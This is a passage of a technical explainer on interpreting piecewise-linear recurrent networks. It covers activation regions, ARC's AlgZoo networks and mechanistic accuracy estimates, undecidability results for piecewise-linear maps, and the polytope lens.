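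A recording can also leave part of a matrix undetermined even when the coordinates are fixed. If the system above starts at $(1, 0)$, unit 2 stays at zero, so any second column would give the same trajectory. A push to unit 2 would determine that column. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) works out which part of a linear system a given experiment determines, and gives a formula for all the systems that fit the data equally well.

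*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) includes known interventions in the fitting. Under its assumptions, the data determine the latent states up to an affine change of coordinates. This holds when the analyst discards the channels at the stimulated sites, as long as the data also include steps without stimulation for every set of discarded channels.

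### Boundaries in smooth systems

The Lorenz equations contain the products $xy$ and $xz$, so their Jacobian changes smoothly with the state, and no boundaries separate regions with different linear dynamics. The three regions of the Lorenz AL-RNN are therefore a property of the model, although the fixed points inside them correspond to fixed points of the system.

When a piecewise-linear model approximates a smooth function, its boundaries depend on how many regions it may use. For example, if we approximate the curve $z^2$ between 0 and 1 with connected straight segments and make the largest error as small as possible, two segments meet at ½, but three meet at ⅓ and ⅔, with no boundary at ½. If the function had a real kink at ½, the approximation would keep a boundary there however many segments we allowed. We can check a fitted network the same way by adding ReLUs and seeing which boundaries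 stay in place. Those that do, with clearly different matrices on either side, suggest a real switch in the system. In the smooth model of Hu and colleagues, a transition width that keeps shrinking as the data increase would also suggest one.

The experiments on the hypothalamus tested a slow direction and its time constant, not the boundaries between rules. A single linear rule with one slow mode would have predicted most of the results, except that the response to the slow group stopped growing after the third pulse. Under a linear rule with a time constant of 100 seconds and equal pulses every 20 seconds, the response would still be at less than half of its final level by then. Vinograd and colleagues conclude that the line attractor has a limited length. The state may have entered a region with a different rule, but the neurons or the fluorescent protein may also have reached their limits.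 An experimenter could test this by pushing the state across a boundary of the fitted model and measuring whether the rate of decay changes there as the matrices of the two regions predict.

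## Does a full list of regions explain a network?

A trained network can be hard to understand even when the matrix of every region is known and simple, because its behaviour depends on the order in which it uses the matrices, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with time. A network with 16 ReLU units has at most 65,536 bitcodes at each step, but over ten steps these can form up to $2^{160}$ sequences, or about $10^{48}$. Each sequence has its own linear map from the inputs to the outputs.

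Whether this prevents an analyst from explaining the network depends on what counts as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has proposed a measurable standard and some very small networks to try it on. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

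### Explaining accuracy from the weights

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Running the network on random inputs and counting the errors also estimates its accuracy, but doesn't explain it.

Mechanistic estimates can be crude. If a network has to choose between ten positions, one could guess without any analysis that it is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computing. For a 16-unit network that reads ten numbers and is right about 95% of the time, ten thousand random runs take about 29 million multiplications and typically give its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate should be as accurate with the same number of multiplications. A single estimate could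 be right by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks.

ARC's stricter test measures surprise in bits. Checking a yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within one part in $2^{11}$ adds about 11. Any part of the accuracy that the explanation leaves surprising adds more. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. Nobody knows that number exactly, but it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

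Neither test requires a person to understand anything. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself if an algorithm can use it to produce the estimate. People may still partly understand a network that fails these tests.

### Ten parameters, six regions

The networks that ARC has studied longest take a sequence of random numbers and output the position of the second largest. They are standard ReLU networks with the input inside the ReLU and no constant terms. The smallest has two units and takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the correct output is the position of the smaller one.

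Rescaling a ReLU unit by a positive factor changes nothing, so ARC sets the input weights to 1 and −1. After the first number, the units have the values $u_1 = \max(0, x_0)$ and $v_1 = \max(0, -x_0)$. After the second, they have the values

$$u = \max(0,\; x_1 - p\,u_1 + q\,v_1), \qquad v = \max(0,\; -x_1 + r\,u_1 - s\,v_1),$$

where $p$ and $s$ are between 0 and 1, and $q$ and $r$ are at least 1. The network picks $x_1$ if $\Delta = \beta v - \alpha u$ is positive and $x_0$ if it is negative, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both positive. The four bits of a run could form 16 activation sequences, but only six occur:

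| Inputs | Units on at the end | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0 > 0,\; x_1 < p x_0$ | $v$ | $\beta(r x_0 - x_1)$ |
| $x_0 > 0,\; p x_0 < x_1 < r x_0$ | both | $(\alpha p + \beta r)x_0 - (\alpha + \beta)x_1$ |
| $x_0 > 0,\; x_1 > r x_0$ | $u$ | $\alpha(p x_0 - x_1)$ |
| $x_0 < 0,\; x_1 > s x_0$ | $u$ | $\alpha(q x_0 - x_1)$ |
| $x_0 < 0,\; q x_0 < x_1 < s x_0$ | both | $(\alpha q + \beta s)x_0 - (\alpha + \beta)x_1$ |
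| $x_0 < 0,\; x_1 < q x_0$ | $v$ | $\beta(s x_0 - x_1)$ |

The answer is always right in the four regions with one unit on. In the first row, for example, $x_1$ is less than $p x_0$ and therefore less than both $x_0$ and $r x_0$, so $\Delta$ is correctly positive.

All the errors occur in the two regions where both units are on. To be always right there, the network needs the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ to have the same size, but in the trained network they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The line $\Delta = 0$ is therefore at an angle of about 1/4,096 radian to the line $x_0 = x_1$, and the network is wrong for inputs between the two lines. Across both regions, these inputs cover about 1/2,048 radian of the full circle of $2\pi$. The inputs have a normal distribution that makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured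 rate.

Sampling is far less efficient here. A sample of 13,000 input pairs would contain one error on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise. The signs of the ten parameters account for 10 bits, and the sizes of the four recurrent weights relative to 1 account for another 4. Comparing the two coefficients in each one-unit region adds 4 more, and the close agreement between the coefficients in the other two regions adds 22. (Judging from the table, 36 bits seem to be enough, since the comparisons in the one-unit regions follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights.) ARC thinks it plausible that training needed about as many bits, because it had to make the coefficients nearly equal. So a list of regions does explain this network.

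The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. If $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are all exactly 1, the two regions that contain the errors disappear.

### Longer sequences, many more regions

Each new step can divide every existing region again. At step $t$ the network has seen $t$ numbers, and within any existing region the boundaries of its $n$ units are hyperplanes through the origin of a $t$-dimensional space. Such hyperplanes can divide a region into at most

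$$2\sum_{r=0}^{t-1}\binom{n-1}{r}$$

parts. Multiplying these limits over all steps gives an upper limit for the whole run:

| Units, inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Possible bit strings | Upper limit on regions | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 16 | 8 | 100% |
| 4, 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 4,096 | 224 | 99.99% |
| 16, 10 | 432 | 95.3% | $10^{48}$ | $10^{33}$ | 99% |

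A computer could easily go through 224 regions, but at five bits each they would add over 1,000 bits of surprise. ARC therefore used approximate symmetries of the 32-parameter network, which let one check cover several regions. The perfect two-unit network has an exact symmetry of this kind. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps its two units, so half of its regions determine the other half. For the 32-parameter network, ARC produced two estimates using different symmetries and different amounts of computing. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

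Checking regions is hopeless for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for parts with a recognisable function. Units 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated circuit:

$$u_2 \leftarrow \max(0,\; u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4 \leftarrow \max(0,\; x - u_2 - u_4).$$

The sum of $u_2$ and $u_4$ is the largest positive number so far. With the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the pair $(u_2, u_4)$ goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.5)$, $(0.5, 0.7)$ and $(1.2, 0)$. The bit of unit 4 is 1 exactly when the newest number exceeds the previous sum.

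Units 1, 6 and 7 build on this circuit. Unit 7 computes the maximum so far minus the newest input. Units 1 and 6 do the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. Such leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network of 22 units that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. (These maxima never fall below zero, so they can't identify the second-largest number when fewer than two inputs are positive. That happens in about 1.1% of sequences and may account for most of the remaining errors.)

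This explains five of the 16 units, and only approximately. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units with units of the hand-built network. The approximation errors also grow as the analysis moves to more complicated units. ARC therefore has no estimate of the 95.3% that can compete with sampling, and says that such an estimate would be a major research breakthrough.

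### Fixing the sequence of active units

Readers of ARC's post have also worked on the 432-parameter network. One described four of its units as approximately linear functions of the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Martin Keane went further and used the activation sequences directly. If $D_t$ is the diagonal matrix of bits after $t$ inputs, the effect of input $x_t$ on the outputs of a network that reads $n$ numbers is

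$$W_{\text{out}}\, D_n W D_{n-1} W \cdots W D_{t+1}\, U\, x_t ,$$

where $W$ holds the recurrent weights and $U$ the input weights. Once the bits are known, the whole product is a single linear operator.

To keep the bits predictable, Keane set every input except the two largest to zero. The pattern of active units after a large input was then quite stable, and relatively few units switched when the positions and sizes of the two numbers changed. This gives a separate operator for each pair of positions, 90 in all.

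The operators fall into two groups. When the largest number comes first, the operators' largest eigenvalues have absolute values between 0.76 and 1.05, and three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the outputs. When the second largest comes first, those absolute values are between 1.37 and 2.91, and a single direction accounts for 87% to 93% of the variance. The number of directions is more informative than the eigenvalues, because eigenvalues describe what happens when an operator acts repeatedly, and the network applies each operator only once per run.

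This is real progress in explaining how the network tells the two orders apart, but the 90 operators cannot predict its 95.3% accuracy. With the other eight inputs set to zero, as in the analysis, the network is right 100% of the time, so all its errors on normal inputs depend on those eight inputs. Keane offered the operators in reply to a request for an estimate of the accuracy, and was unsure whether they met the request.

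ARC has since made progress with feedforward networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of running the network on examples. The method clearly outperforms sampling when the layers are wide and the weights are random. ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

### Questions that no general procedure can answer

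There is a further limit for networks that run indefinitely, because some questions about piecewise-linear maps are undecidable. Such a map can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and no procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop.

The imitation works by storing the tape in the digits of numbers. Take a tape with the symbols 0 and 1, and write the part to the right of the machine's head in base 4, with the digit 0 for the symbol 0 and the digit 2 for the symbol 1. The symbols 1, 0, 1 followed by zeros become

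$$x = \tfrac{2}{4} + \tfrac{0}{16} + \tfrac{2}{64} = 0.53125 .$$

The first symbol is 1 exactly when $x$ is at least 0.5, so a region boundary at 0.5 can separate 1 from 0. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 deletes that symbol and leaves 0.125, the code for 0, 1. Dividing by 4 and adding 0.5 puts a new 1 in front. A second number stores the left part of the tape, and one of the two also stores the machine's internal state. Each instruction is then an affine rule that applies in one box of the plane, and each step of the map performs one step of the machine.

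Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) proved in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* that two dimensions are enough for such universal computation. It follows, as *Undecidable problems* (2012) states, that no procedure can determine, for every piecewise-linear map of the plane and every starting point with rational coordinates, whether the trajectory reaches the origin. The question is decidable for a single affine map in any number of dimensions, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023), but it was still open in 2023 for maps of a line with two pieces.

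The problem remains for continuous maps. The code above never uses the digits 1 and 3, so the boxes do not touch, and continuous pieces can fill the gaps between them. *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 1999) proves that no procedure can decide whether all trajectories converge to the origin, even for continuous piecewise-linear maps in three dimensions. It proves the same for networks of clipped units, which are linear between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs can form a clipped unit, so the result also holds for shallow PLRNNs as a class.

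A search for cycles therefore cannot always settle whether a network converges. Blondel and colleagues show that, for their networks, one procedure will eventually confirm convergence if all trajectories converge, and another will eventually find a cycle away from the origin if there is one. Both run forever on networks that neither converge nor have such a cycle, such as a rotation that never returns to its starting point. The growth in the number of activation sequences cannot be computed in general either. *Reachability problems for PAMs* (2015) cites Koiran's proof that the topological entropy of iterated piecewise affine maps is uncomputable.

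A particular trained network may still be possible to analyze. The theorems rule out a procedure that works for every map, but many maps are easy to analyze, such as those that bring all states closer together at every step. Blondel and colleagues also give a procedure that decides convergence whenever the weight matrix of their networks is symmetric.

The imitation also needs unlimited precision, because it stores distant parts of the tape in low-order digits, which even slight noise erases. A network of 16 units that stores each value in 32 bits has at most $2^{512}$ states, so without input it must eventually repeat itself, although this could take too long to observe.

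Finally, the undecidability theorems assume unlimited time. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) studies decidable versions of these questions, including those with a limit on the number of steps. The AlgZoo network stops after ten numbers, so the theorems don't apply to it. It is still hard to analyze because it has so many regions and no one knows a shortcut for working through them.

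### Leaving out rare regions

Trained networks visit few of their possible regions, but those few can still form many sequences. One model of the Rössler system, for example, visits 45 of its 1,024 possible regions. If each of the 45 had two possible successors, there would be 23,040 paths of ten regions.

Rare regions can also matter more than common ones. In the ten-parameter network, an analyst who ignored the two regions with both units on would wrongly predict perfect accuracy, even if inputs rarely fell there. Leaving out rare regions is reasonable for describing what a network usually does but risky for predicting when it fails.

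### Grouping similar regions

Another reply is to describe groups of regions instead of single ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for feedforward networks, where layers take the place of time steps. The paper calls the regions polytopes and identifies each one by the bits of all the ReLUs across several layers, much like an activation sequence. Neighbouring polytopes usually have similar linear maps, so a group of them could serve as a unit of meaning.

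To test this, they recorded codes from the language model GPT-2 small and used an algorithm to cluster them. Examples with similar meanings ended up together, even though the codes only show which units are on. One cluster contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials.

Black and colleagues also compared pairs of images in an image classifier. For each pair, they counted the bits that differed between the two codes and divided that count by the distance between the two activity patterns. This gives the density of region boundaries between the patterns. The density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output.

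In the online discussion of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, a commenter objected that even a network with random weights has polytopes, so their existence doesn't show what a network has learned. The density test partly answers this objection, because an untrained network did not show the lower density within classes. Other results are less favourable to the polytope lens. Some directions in activity space kept a single meaning across many polytopes, so crossing the boundaries between them made little difference. Scaling up an activity pattern also often changed the predicted class where there were few boundaries.

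Black and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their clusters do not separate a meaning into parts that an analyst could recombine. Another commenter asked how polytopes would help to isolate what photographs of sunny days have in common and add it to a photograph of a duck. Black and colleagues replied that this was one of the major open questions.

Grouping also discards detail that ARC's standard requires. The error rate of the ten-parameter network comes entirely from a mismatch of one part in 2,048 between two coefficients. Any grouping of similar maps would probably lose that mismatch. The grouping also has to preserve how the regions fit together. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) proves that two networks can have the same list of activation patterns but decision boundaries with different topologies.

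For some tasks, we can group the states themselves. *Opening the AI black box*, by Michaud, Liao and colleagues, converts trained recurrent networks into finite-state machines and then into Python programs. The method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. A short program is much easier to read than a list of regions, but it fully explains the original network only if it also reproduces the network's mistakes.

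### Training a simpler network instead

The remaining reply is to limit the nonlinearity during training, as in an AL-RNN with only a few ReLU units, but this produces a new network. Reducing and retraining an existing network can also replace its mechanism, as co-training did in Smith and colleagues' three-bit memory network.

Even a complete understanding of a replacement can leave most of the original network's errors unexplained, as ARC's hand-built networks show. The trained 432-parameter network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-built one on about 1%, so on at least about 3.7% of sequences the trained network is wrong and the hand-built one is right.

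Limiting nonlinearity makes more sense before there is a network to explain, because someone still choosing a design can train an AL-RNN, use it and analyse that same network. The number of possible activation sequences still grows with time, but much more slowly. With two ReLU units, ten steps allow about a million sequences instead of $10^{48}$, few enough for a computer to check one by one, but 30 steps allow about $10^{18}$.
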